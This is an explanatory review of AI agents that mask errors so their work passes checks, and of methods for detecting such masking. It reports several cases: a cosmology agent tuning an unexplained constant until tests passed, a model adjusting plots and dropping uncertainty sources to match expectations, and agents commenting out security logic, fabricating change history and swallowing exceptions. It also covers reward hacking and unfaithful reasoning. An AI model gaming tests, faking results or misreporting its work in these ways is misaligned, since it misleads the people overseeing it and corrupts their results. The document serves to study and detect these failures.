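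Here f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and σ_v² and σ_BAO² set the overall amount of blurring. Σ² equals σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1). The second value is about three times the first if f is 0.72, roughly its value at the redshift of the tests.

Nguyen first told the agent, without mentioning any physics, that the whole structure of its calculation might be wrong. The agent defended its design and kept tuning. When Nguyen brought up direction-dependent blurring and proposed a redesign, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 2% or less.

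Nguyen counts this fault among those that escaped the oracle tests, but the tests correctly failed throughout the 33 sessions, although they didn't reveal the cause. The patch came afterwards, once the remaining error was small enough for one constant to offset.

Seven of the nine spectra now passed, and two missed by 1% to 2% near the ripples. The agent traced the problem to the simplest part of the calculation,

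P(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²)P_w(k),

where k is the inverse of the length scale, P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum and P_w is the ripples. This formula still used the same Σ² in every direction. The agent put a multiplier α on the correction (1 + Σ²k²), tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought the worst error in all nine spectra below 1%. It then committed the change to the project with every test passing.

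Setting α to 0 raised errors in the spectra of true positions above 1%, which Nguyen took as a sign that the constant was compensating for a structural fault. The test isn't conclusive by itself, since removing a genuine physical term would also cause errors. But setting α to 1 restores the original formula, which had failed on the two redshift spectra. So α = 0.27 looks like a compromise between spectra that needed different corrections, as one would expect if a single number stood in for a quantity that varies with direction.

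Nguyen also asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had no derivation for α and that α appeared nowhere in the reference program. The correct fix, which replaced the patch after 50 minutes, took three lines of code and moved the formula into the part of the program that already calculated Σ²(μ) for each direction. All nine spectra then passed with no tuned constant.

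Since f depends on the cosmological parameters, a fixed 0.27 can't follow it when they change. Nguyen concludes that the patched code would give wrong predictions for any other set of parameters, but reports no figure for the error. Nguyen also says the patch passed because the tests used the same parameters as the tuning, which is puzzling because, by the same account, tests at several sets of parameters were in use from the start of the project. Perhaps the agent didn't run the varied tests before committing, or the errors stayed within the tolerance.

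According to Nguyen, the agent did not see a violation of the rule because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The theory has legitimate free parameters, each standing for a specific physical effect, and α superficially resembles them. Nguyen writes that the agent followed the literal rule and missed the principle. But as Nguyen describes the rule, a multiplier tuned until the tests pass seems to break the literal rule too. The development log and commit history are public, but the session transcripts no longer existed when Nguyen audited the project, so nobody can check how the agent reasoned at the time.

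### Adjusted plots in a particle-physics paper

The cosmology agent had to satisfy an automated test. In a second case from physics, the check was a professor looking at plots.

In a March 2026 essay for Anthropic, Harvard physicist Schwartz described how Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a research calculation under supervision. The calculation was meant to correct a prediction about the debris from electron-positron collisions at a point where the standard approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem that a second-year graduate student might get and gave the model only text prompts. Within three days, it had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations.

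Schwartz read the draft closely and questioned a term containing ln(3). The model replied, "You're right, I was just masking the problem." Schwartz then found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ.

A later plot had a similar problem. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined hard, jet and soft variations. The model dropped the hard variations as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Leaving out a source of uncertainty may not change the central prediction, but it makes the prediction look more certain than it is. The final, correct plot looked similar to the faked one, so nobody could have told which was correct by looking.

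The model also wrote code that was guaranteed to pass a limiting-value check. In a limiting case of the full calculation, a factor becomes 1 and the result should reduce to a simpler known expression. The model had coded the result as that expression multiplied by the factor, so setting the factor to 1 gave the expected answer even though the formula left out the physics. This example shows that code can satisfy a limiting case and still be wrong everywhere else, although Nguyen's agent had not designed its code to pass at α = 0.

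The most serious fault was a wrong central formula rather than a patch. The model had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the error was, but the model fixed it after one prompt.

Schwartz found the errors by questioning individual terms, repeatedly asking the model to recheck its work, and walking it through the field's standard cross-checks. GPT and Gemini also checked the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign but didn't guarantee correctness, since all three missed the same terms in a few places.

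Schwartz writes that the model "faked results", hoping that nobody would notice. The altered plots support the claim of faking, but the hope is a guess about motive. The model's admission doesn't add much, because the model wrote it under criticism. Schwartz also observed that, under pressure, the model would eventually give whatever answer seemed to be wanted, and the admission could be one of those answers.

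### Masked errors without a patch

Other reports describe wrong code that passed its tests although the agent had apparently added nothing to hide the error. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) documents a program for simulating magnetised gas in space, which Ho built with coding agents in 60 logged sessions between July 8 and August 30, 2026. In one session, the agent adapted a published method for calculating gas flow between neighbouring grid cells. The method contains a correction for gas that moves much more slowly than sound, but the agent's version lacked a pressure term, so the correction had no effect.

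The code still passed the standard shock tests. Shocks involve fast flow, and the correction fades as the flow approaches the speed of sound, so these tests could easily miss the error. This resembles the error in relu(x − 2), where the test inputs never reach the region that matters. Ho reports that catching the error in the code required checking the algebra line by line against the original paper.

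Ho also warns that an agent can make a test pass by widening its error tolerance, but describes no case of this. In this project the agent wrote the tests, but a person approved every tolerance. For tests of how quickly errors shrink on finer grids, the team first measured the rate and then set the threshold just below it.

The same program also includes a more principled correction. In very fast flow, nearly all the energy is kinetic, so calculating the heat energy means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, the same problem that affects the shortcut formula for variance. Aether.jl can track entropy separately and use it to recalculate the heat energy when the subtraction becomes unreliable, rather than relying only on a minimum value.

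*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, covers eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. The problems included changed numerical defaults and silently skipped cases, both of which can leave the output looking plausible. In seven of the eight projects, the contributors used their own checks to decide when the work was finished, because they could not trust the agents' assessments.

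One of the projects rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, and then added new methods to it. The first versions of these methods gave plausible overall results but contained defects, which the contributors found by testing them on simulated data with known answers. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, a commentary on the field report, gives an overall correlation of 0.991, with 11 of 14 parameters outside the permitted error. Correlation can be high even when estimates are inaccurate. If every estimate were 10% too large, the correlation with the true values would still be 1.

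In another project, the agent changed the main program of HelixForge, a tool that inserts known mutations into DNA data, in response to a false alarm from an audit. Li and colleagues don't call this a patch, and the agent may have believed the audit. Still, an agent that changes code to satisfy a check can do damage whether the fault is in the code or the check.

### Default values and swallowed exceptions

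The everyday counterpart of a fudge factor is code that continues after a failure as if nothing had happened. When a program can't complete an operation, it normally raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it and handles the problem. Code that catches an exception and continues without passing the failure on is said to swallow it.

*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, gives a typical example. A function reads a number from a database, and if the query fails for any reason, it logs a warning and returns 0. The rest of the program therefore receives 0 whether the connection was lost, the table name was misspelled or the stored number is actually 0. If the number is the price of an item in a shop, the shop may give the item away. This function is also more likely to pass a test than a function that stops with an error.

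In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) describes a scanner he wrote to look for code that conceals failure, such as a function that returns the status "ok" whether or not it saved the data. Parris ran the scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, or about 415 and 231 in total.

The difference is suggestive, but what counts as serious depends on the scanner's own rules, and Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged code is intentional. The rules also cover unsafe retries and missing tests, among other things, so the figures are not rates of swallowed exceptions. When Parris had a language model inspect the code instead, it reported one problem for every 44 the scanner flagged. Parris sees this as the same tendency to suppress failures, but it might equally mean that the scanner flags a lot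 of harmless code.

Scanning finished files also can't establish why an exception handler is there. For example, a programmer may want a website to show a default picture when the real one fails to load. Only a record of the work would show whether a default was part of the design, as it is here, or an output patch.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 issues that users had filed on the public pages of 13 coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. In one, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, which switches the code off without deleting it. In another, an agent fabricated part of a project's change history to conceal errors. They also describe agents that suppressed errors when they should have stopped. They rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical severity.

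### Why the reports give no rate

These accounts show that output patches occur in real work, and in the two physics cases an expert worked out what the agent had done. They don't show how often this happens. Nguyen's single patch in 57 sessions can't support an estimate because it comes from one agent, one project and one supervisor. It's unclear how many of Ho's 40 sessions that needed intervention involved a patch, if any, because Ho sorted them by technical area. Li and colleagues gathered their cases from people who had already completed a project, and they describe the sample as selected.

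Larger collections have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents from public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, putting 45 (1.2%) under test tampering and 87 under metric spoofing. These figures count complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions produced none. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a suspicious constant. A patch that hides an error well may never be reported, because the user sees only passing tests.

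Controlled tests have a known number of runs, but so far they measure something broader than output patching. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate that Faisal (2026) mentions in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal's example of cheating is an agent that freed up storage space by deleting a large file another team was still using. That has little to do with making a wrong value look right, so a model's cheating rate on this test may differ a good deal from how often it patches outputs.

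### Possible causes

*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* attributes such patches to reinforcement learning that penalises crashes and failed tests. Parris proposes a related cause, that people rating a model's code mark down a crash more heavily than a wrong result. Either could be true, and a patch can earn more reward than an attempted repair. But neither source tests its explanation, and none of the case reports compares an agent with the same model before such training. Nguyen's agent could also see and rerun the tests, which may have been enough to produce the patch regardless of training.

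A comparison between older and newer models is slightly more informative. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Jamie Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a missing column of data, a problem that no code change could properly solve. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss argues that newer assistants more often produce code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong. This would fit a growing role for reinforcement learning, but the test was small, and successive versions also differ in many other ways.

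Schwartz's explanation is that the model "loves to please". This fits the case in which the professor wanted attractive plots and got them. It fits the cosmology case less well, because Nguyen had written that a fudge factor would not be welcome, although the agent may have given more weight to the wish for passing tests. The explanation is also compatible with reward training as a cause, since a habit of pleasing people could come from training on their ratings.

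Models may also be imitating the code they learned from. Human programmers use unexplained constants and swallow exceptions too, as Parris's findings in human-written files suggest, and a model could pick up both habits without being rewarded for them. Imitation seems a better explanation for a routine exception handler than for α = 0.27, which the agent found by searching for a value that satisfied the tests. If AI-written code conceals failures more often than comparable human code, imitation alone would not explain the difference, but Parris's comparison is probably too rough to show whether there is one.

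Vague instructions do not fully explain these cases, since Nguyen had a written rule and Schwartz had named the three variations that the uncertainty band should include. Schwartz also gave the model standing instructions never to use phrases such as "for consistency" to skip steps, and found that this helped only a little. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether clearer instructions reduce a different kind of cheating, mostly looking up the answers to cybersecurity exercises. Explicit prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions.

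Finally, the agents may have lacked the ability to find the real error. Both made the correct repair quickly once the physicists told them where the problem was. An agent that can't find the cause can still finish the task by adjusting the result. This may well be part of the explanation in both cases. It explains why the agent didn't repair the cosmology formula, but not why it committed α = 0.27 instead of reporting that two spectra still failed.

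## Checks that detect a masked error

Nguyen and Schwartz found their agents' patches because they knew the physics and asked where particular terms came from. Few projects have an expert with that much time, and training produces too many solutions for anyone to read. Checks that need less expert time either have a language model read the working or test the computation in a way that stops the last operation from hiding an error.

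### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to grade each step of a solution. Given the problem and the steps so far, it scores the next step, often between 0 and 1. In the area problem, the step "the area is the integral of x² − x" should get a low score. The calculation of this integral as −1/6 is correct, so it could get a high score, but dropping the minus sign without giving a reason should get a low one.

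*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to each point, so once one step is false or doesn't follow, everything after it counts as wrong. This avoids having to score a correct calculation that rests on an earlier mistake, and the task becomes finding the first error. The approach works well for masked errors because a correct 1/6 on the last line can't cancel the mistake. But it also penalises a solution that makes a slip and later corrects it, whereas Mang and colleagues tell their AI judge to excuse corrected slips.

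Training such a model requires labels for individual steps, which people are slow to produce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automated method, in which another model finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the reference answer. Suppose a wrong subtraction gives −1/6, and seven of ten attempts then drop the minus sign and reach the reference answer, 1/6. The subtraction gets a label of 0.7, so the process reward model learns from the same answer check it was supposed to improve on. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having a language model judge whether the step itself is correct, even if later reasoning reaches the right answer.

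Process reward models also accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection, 73% of the labelled steps but only 14% of the full solutions are correct, so a model can do well by accepting most steps.

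To reduce this bias, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the model on pairs of next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. Some of the wrong steps came from later in the same solution, such as the final root of a quadratic equation written before the simplifications that lead to it. This could help the model catch miracle steps, which are true statements that appear before anything supports them. After retraining, the model accepted 47% of incorrect steps, but the share of correct steps it accepted fell to 87%.

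These rates matter more when a solution has several steps. Suppose a solution passes only if all six of its steps pass, and the model's mistakes are independent. The original model would pass 75% of sound solutions and 55% of those with one wrong step. The retrained model would pass 44% and 24%, so it would separate the two groups better but reject more than half of the sound solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work. They consider a user who generates many solutions and keeps one that the checker passes. Let p be the share of solutions that are good and α the chance that the checker passes a bad one. If it passes every good one, the chance that the chosen solution is good approaches

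p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of candidates grows. When p is 1/2 and α is 1/2, this limit is 2/3, however many solutions the user generates. If the checker instead rejects some good solutions but never passes a bad one, generating more candidates eventually solves the problem.

### Judging each step with a prompted model

Guo and colleagues built ParaStepVerifier, a checker that prompts existing language models. A program splits a solution into steps and joins very short ones to their neighbours. For each step, the model receives the whole solution but judges whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone. The solution passes only if every step does. The program checks the steps in parallel, which keeps the running time close to that of a single reading.

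The prompt lists the error categories that the human annotators used, but leaves out calculation errors because Guo and colleagues think other software can often handle them. This is a drawback for detecting masked errors, since taking the absolute value of an answer hides an arithmetic slip that flips its sign.

They measure performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags. Then

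F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a checker flags 12 solutions and catches 8 of the 10 flawed ones, its precision is 8/12, its recall is 8/10 and its F1 is about 0.73.

ParaStepVerifier raised the F1 of Gemini-2.0-flash from 75.89% to 83.39% on the 204 solutions in MathOlympiadEval. Guo and colleagues also tested the error list and the step splitting separately. The table includes the number of wrong verdicts, calculated from the only set of counts that seems to fit their published scores.

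| Method | F1, Gemini-2.0-flash | Wrong verdicts out of 204 | F1, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole solution | 75.89% | 61 | 52.91% |
| Separate steps, no list of errors | 73.68% | 65 | 57.56% |
| One reading with the list of errors | 82.78% | 47 | 66.67% |
| ParaStepVerifier (both) | 83.39% | 45 | 74.29% |

For Gemini-2.0-flash, nearly all the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. Also splitting the solution into steps changed the total by only two verdicts, though it helped QwQ-32B more. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.26% with a single reading and no list of what to look for, but cost $9.32 to run on the whole set, compared with $0.97 for ParaStepVerifier with Gemini-2.0-flash.

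F1 can overstate the quality of a checker that rejects too many solutions. The scores on the 62 IMO problems imply that every solution was flawed, so a checker that rejected everything would get an F1 of 100%. On the 146 problems that ask for an answer, 88 solutions were flawed, and the same checker would get an F1 of 75%.

ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, uses the name F1 for a different measure, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on fully correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). A checker that rejects every solution scores 0 on this measure.

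### Grading against a rubric

The process reward models and ParaStepVerifier use general standards for every problem. Mang and colleagues instead give their checker, the rubric reward model, a separate marking scheme for each one. They built it in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method and name actions that a grader can observe, such as stating why two slopes make a right angle. Mang and colleagues drop problems where Gemini's own answer disagrees with the reference.
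2. Gemini uses the rubrics to score solutions by a small model and by Gemini itself, giving each a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learns to reproduce these scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 − |predicted score − target score|/10, so predicting 7 when the target is 10 earns 0.7.

For the area problem, a rubric might give points for finding where the curves cross and for showing which is higher. A solver who subtracted in the wrong order and dropped the minus sign would lose the points for the second step, despite reaching the correct answer of 1/6.

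Mang and colleagues compared three ways of finding correct answers with unsound working:

| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rubric reward model | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted with the six kinds of flaw | 0.549 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.381 |

The Qwen3-4B prompt mentions errors that disappear because the question asks for an absolute value or a rounded number, so a warning about masking was not enough for a model of this size.

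The comparison doesn't show that the rubrics caused the difference. The rubric model had learned from thousands of Gemini's judgements, and Gemini had also written the rubric for each problem. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubric format from the effect of Gemini's quality as a teacher. They didn't test Gemini as a direct step-by-step scorer, which they estimate would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

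A high score from the rubric model is evidence of sound working but doesn't guarantee it. Of the solutions it scored 10, 17.6% had unsound working, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the same list of flaws. Mang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 against human labels, but that score measures how well it identifies *sound* solutions. The same counts give an F1 of 0.85 for identifying flawed solutions, which is what Guo and colleagues measured. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 flawed solutions but also flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Mang and colleagues say it makes very few false accusations, which seems to conflict with their own table.

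### Stronger checkers in 2026

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of checkers on 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. Eighteen experts labelled the answers and the working. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, judged 88.56% of the solutions correctly.

The models did much worse on solutions with a correct answer but flawed working. Wang, Guo and colleagues report results on such solutions for eight models, not including the strongest ones. GPT-OSS-120B judged 81.64% of all solutions correctly but caught only 45.92% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. CompassVerifier, a model built for checking answers, caught 4.66%. A model can therefore score well overall but do poorly on the cases that an answer check misses.

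The figure for GPT-OSS-120B probably understates how well it performs, though. Wang, Guo and colleagues used the model to select the test solutions, running it eight times on each and keeping only those on which its verdicts varied. A model whose verdicts vary on every item will score near 50% on many of them, so GPT-OSS-120B might do considerably better on ordinary solutions.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a checker that presents each step of an argument as a change from one state to the next and sends different kinds of step to specialised judges. It caught 90 of 95 proofs with planted errors, while the same model, GPT-5.5, caught 79 when it judged each proof as a whole. Most of the gap came from hidden premises, where the checker caught 29 of 32 and whole-proof judging caught 20. This is encouraging because dropping the minus sign in the area problem also relies on a hidden premise, that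 the curves don't cross. But all 95 proofs were faulty, so the test can't measure how often the checker rejects good ones.

Finding the first error in an argument is harder than recognising bad steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested both on 100 artificial solutions of seven to ten steps. Gemini-3.1 classified steps as valid or invalid with an accuracy of 0.941 and found the first unsupported step with an accuracy of 0.825. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.479 and 0.160. In a patched solution, a checker that detects only the dropped minus sign would correctly reject the working but miss the wrong subtraction that made the patch necessary.

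### Style and formatting

Checkers that read text can also respond to features unrelated to correctness. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a process reward model giving a score of 0.973 to a solution step that requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. Song and colleagues think such models learn to reward stock phrases, step length and other stylistic features that happened to correlate with good labels in their training data.

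They looked for these habits in the model's internal activity. They used a second network to break the activity into simpler features and picked out those unusually active on wrong steps with high scores. They then recalculated each step's score as an average over different strengths of these features. Using the corrected scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. But the scores of the overrated steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave the impossible inequality above 0.93.

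General-purpose judges have similar weaknesses. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave 0.25 or 0.5 points out of 1 to submissions that contained only a restatement of the problem and an error message. Its grading comments acknowledged that there was no mathematical argument and attributed the credit to context and formatting.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) tested formatting more directly. Su told GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to answers to factual questions without changing the content, and then had it grade both versions. The share marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for models that had not already learned to exploit the judge. Su did not check the reformatted answers against the reference answers, so some of the rise could be due to GPT-4o correcting answers as it reformatted them. Bullet points may also have less effect on judges of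 mathematical working than on judges of factual answers.

Formatting is a particular worry for masked errors because a patched solution can look tidy. For example, "Since area is positive, we take the absolute value" reads like a careful remark even when it hides a sign error.

### Testing the computation

Tests of the computation don't depend on how well the written working reads. There are several ways to keep the final absolute value in the area problem from hiding the wrong subtraction.

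**One check is to inspect the value before the last operation.** On the interval [0, 1], the value is −1/6. A negative value for an area is a reason to recheck the working, though it doesn't prove there is an error. On [0, 2], the value is 2/3 and nothing looks wrong. A grader would need a reference value for this intermediate result, and different valid methods may produce different intermediate results.

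An examiner can ask for a signed quantity instead of the area, such as the integral of the line's height minus the parabola's. On [0, 1], the right answer is 1/6 and the faulty working gives −1/6. On [0, 2], the right answer is −2/3 and the faulty working gives 2/3. Similarly, an examiner can ask for m and n separately instead of m + n, or for a full count instead of its remainder. But the question about the curves also tells the solver which way to subtract, which is the decision the faulty working got wrong. And a solver who correctly finds −2/3 may still wrongly think the area is 2/3.

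**Changing the numbers** exposes the error only if the curves cross inside the new interval. On an interval from 0 to b, they don't cross inside it when b is at most 1, so the patched answer is always right, and changing [0, 1] to [0, 1/2] doesn't reveal the error. When b is greater than 1, the patched answer is always too small. The error is clearest at b = 3/2, where the positive and negative parts cancel exactly and the patched method gives an area of 0 instead of 1/3.

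If a test picks b at random between 0 and 2, each new interval has a 50% chance of exposing the patch, and five intervals have a 97% chance of exposing it at least once. An examiner who knows what the patch assumes can do better by choosing an interval that violates the assumption.

*PRIME* includes an even simpler case. A model uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The answer, 4π, is correct because 2πr and πr² are equal when r is 2. Any other positive radius exposes the mistake. With r = 3, the model's formula gives 6π instead of 9π.

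A program is easy to test with new numbers because the same code can run again. With a written solution, a model given a new version of the question may use a different method, so its new answer is weak evidence about the old working. Someone has to either apply the original method to the new numbers or ask the model many variants and measure how often it succeeds. The new numbers also have to change the output, which the input-sensitivity filters for KernelBench check in advance. Nguyen used a variation of this test, setting α to 0 in the cosmology code to change the suspicious constant instead of the problem.

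A program can stop with an error message when a quantity that should be positive comes out negative, instead of silently clipping it or taking its absolute value. On [0, 1], subtracting in the wrong order gives −1/6, so the program would stop. On [0, 2], the wrong order gives 2/3 and would pass the check, while the right order gives −2/3 and would stop the program. That error is still helpful because it shows the programmer that a single integral can't be the area.

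A better check is to test the condition that makes the formula valid. The single-integral rule requires the subtracted curve to be the lower one throughout the interval, so the program can test for negative differences at many points before integrating. This check rejects the wrong subtraction on both intervals, because x² − x is −0.25 at x = 0.5, and the right subtraction on [0, 2], because x − x² is −0.75 at x = 1.5.

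The table shows what each check does with the faulty solution, which integrates x² − x and takes the absolute value.

| Check | Interval [0, 1] | Interval [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answer | Passes with 1/6 | Fails: 2/3 instead of 1 |
| Look for a negative value before the last operation | Flags −1/6 | Misses the error |
| Ask for the signed integral | Fails: −1/6 instead of 1/6 | Fails: 2/3 instead of −2/3 |
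| Stop if the integral is negative | Stops | Misses the error |
| Stop if the difference is negative anywhere | Stops | Stops |

A program that computes a variance should clip a negative result to zero only if rounding can explain it and the rounding error is negligible. Otherwise, the program should stop.

A coding agent could still catch and ignore the resulting exception, so a reviewer should look for changes to both the checks and the calculation.

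### When the working is not how the model got the answer

Even a reader who makes no mistakes can judge only the reasoning the model wrote down. The model may have reached its answer another way and then written a plausible derivation, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) disguised the correct answer as a problem ID in one set of mathematics problems. One model wrote an ordinary-looking solution that reached the planted answer, 6, without mentioning the ID. When they removed the ID, the model answered 5.

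One check, used in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, is to swap in a wrong hint and count a solution as genuine only if it stays correct. In one experiment with this check, a model trained on problems with planted answers got 67.9% of test problems right when the hint was present, but only 5.7% counted as genuine.

That test works only when the experimenter knows where the hint is. Wang, Pham and colleagues therefore developed a method, GRIFT, that looks for signs of hacking in the model's parameters. It works as follows:

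1. For each solution, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to write that solution. To save computing time, GRIFT does this only for small add-on modules in five of the model's layers.
2. Compress the gradient into a shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint, and scale it to a standard length.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two groups by similarity.
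4. Inspect the 16 solutions nearest the centre of each group and decide which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models stood in for the human expert.
5. Score every solution by its distance from the two centres.

If h is the squared distance from the centre of the hacking group and g the squared distance from the other centre, the score is

e^(−h) / (e^(−h) + e^(−g)).

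A solution halfway between the two centres scores 0.5, and one closer to the hacking group scores more.

On programming problems with planted answers, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the right answer, scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. On multiple-choice logic questions with no planted hint, the F1 scores were about 80% for GRIFT, 60% for TRACE and 40% for the language model that read the reasoning.

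The logic questions are closer to masked errors, because the hacks there were correct choices reached through faulty reasoning. But GPT-5 labeled this set by reading the reasoning and comparing it with the correct solution, so a strong enough model could find the evidence in the text. On these questions, GRIFT outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker model than GPT-5 that may not have been given the correct solution.

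GRIFT also works best when hacks and genuine solutions form two sizeable groups. In the mathematics experiment, its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of the solutions were hacks, because the sorting method tends to form groups of similar size. The opposite imbalance, with a few patches among thousands of ordinary solutions, might cause the same problem. Patches also vary more than a single planted hint does, and only the developer can calculate gradients for a model whose parameters are private. The method is promising for screening solutions during training, but Wang, Pham and colleagues did not test it on output patches.

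How much unfaithful working matters depends on what the check is for. If every written step is valid, the working proves the answer, even if the model remembered the answer and found the argument afterwards. But working found this way is weaker evidence that the model could solve a similar problem whose answer it has never seen.

### Machine-checked proof

The most reliable way to check every step is to write the proof in a formal language and verify it with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. The proof assistant accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the results already proved. It therefore rejects a false step even when the conclusion is right and the proof is well formatted.

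A proof assistant ignores comments, and a proof's length makes no difference to its verdict, whereas either could influence a language model that judges formal proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, includes incorrect proofs with comments that defend the flawed reasoning, and long, sophisticated-looking proofs that fail.

Suppose x is 5, but a solver believes it is −5 and has to prove that |x| = 5. The solver can't prove x = −5 as an intermediate step, because it is false. Taking the absolute value therefore no longer hides the error, and only a proof that avoids the false step will pass.

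The formal statement may still not mean what the original question meant. Suppose the question asks for the area between y = x² and y = x from x = 0 to x = 2, which is 1. If a model puts the absolute value outside the integral of x² − x instead of inside when it formalizes the problem, the result is 2/3. A proof assistant would accept a correct proof of that result, even though it doesn't answer the original question.

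The correct statement is that the integral of |x − x²| from 0 to 2 is 1. A reader who knows the definition of area between curves can spot the difference in one line, which is much easier than checking a long derivation. For harder problems, the statement may depend on many definitions, and the reader must also check those and any axioms the model has added.

Formal proof also can't fix a badly designed task. On KernelBench's Task 80, for instance, one could prove (ignoring rounding and overflow) that a kernel returning only zeros matches the reference, even though it skips the matrix multiplication.

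## Training experiments that reward the working as well as the answer

A check on the working can also supply the reward. Before today's reasoning models, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on answers alone needed few labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on steps substantially reduced errors in the working. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released the PRM800K step labels and showed that supervising steps can improve reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards.

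### A rubric reward against a final-answer reward

Mang and colleagues ran the comparison most relevant to masked errors. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on the same set of about 9,000 mathematics problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other received the rubric reward model's score for the whole solution, rescaled to between 0 and 1. All other settings were the same.

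Their main measure, Verified Pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N attempts has both the right answer and working that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. It works like CoT-Pass@K but uses a stronger judge. The table gives results on the 30 AIME 2024 problems with 1,024 attempts. Mang and colleagues report the second and third rows, and the first row is the sum of those two.

| AIME 2024, N = 1,024 | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
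|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one correct answer with accepted working | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |

Much of the rise from 26.7% to 62.6% comes from solving more problems at all, since the first row also rose by 26 points. The working also improved. Among the problems that each model solved at least once, the share with an accepted solution rose from 46% to 75%.

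The best of 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of what a typical solution looks like. The human labels are more useful for that purpose. Annotators read the correct answers from four attempts per problem on four benchmarks.

| Human labels | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound working | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound working | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |

The rubric-trained model wrote 21% more sound solutions and almost the same number of unsound ones. The unsound share fell from 38% to 33%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

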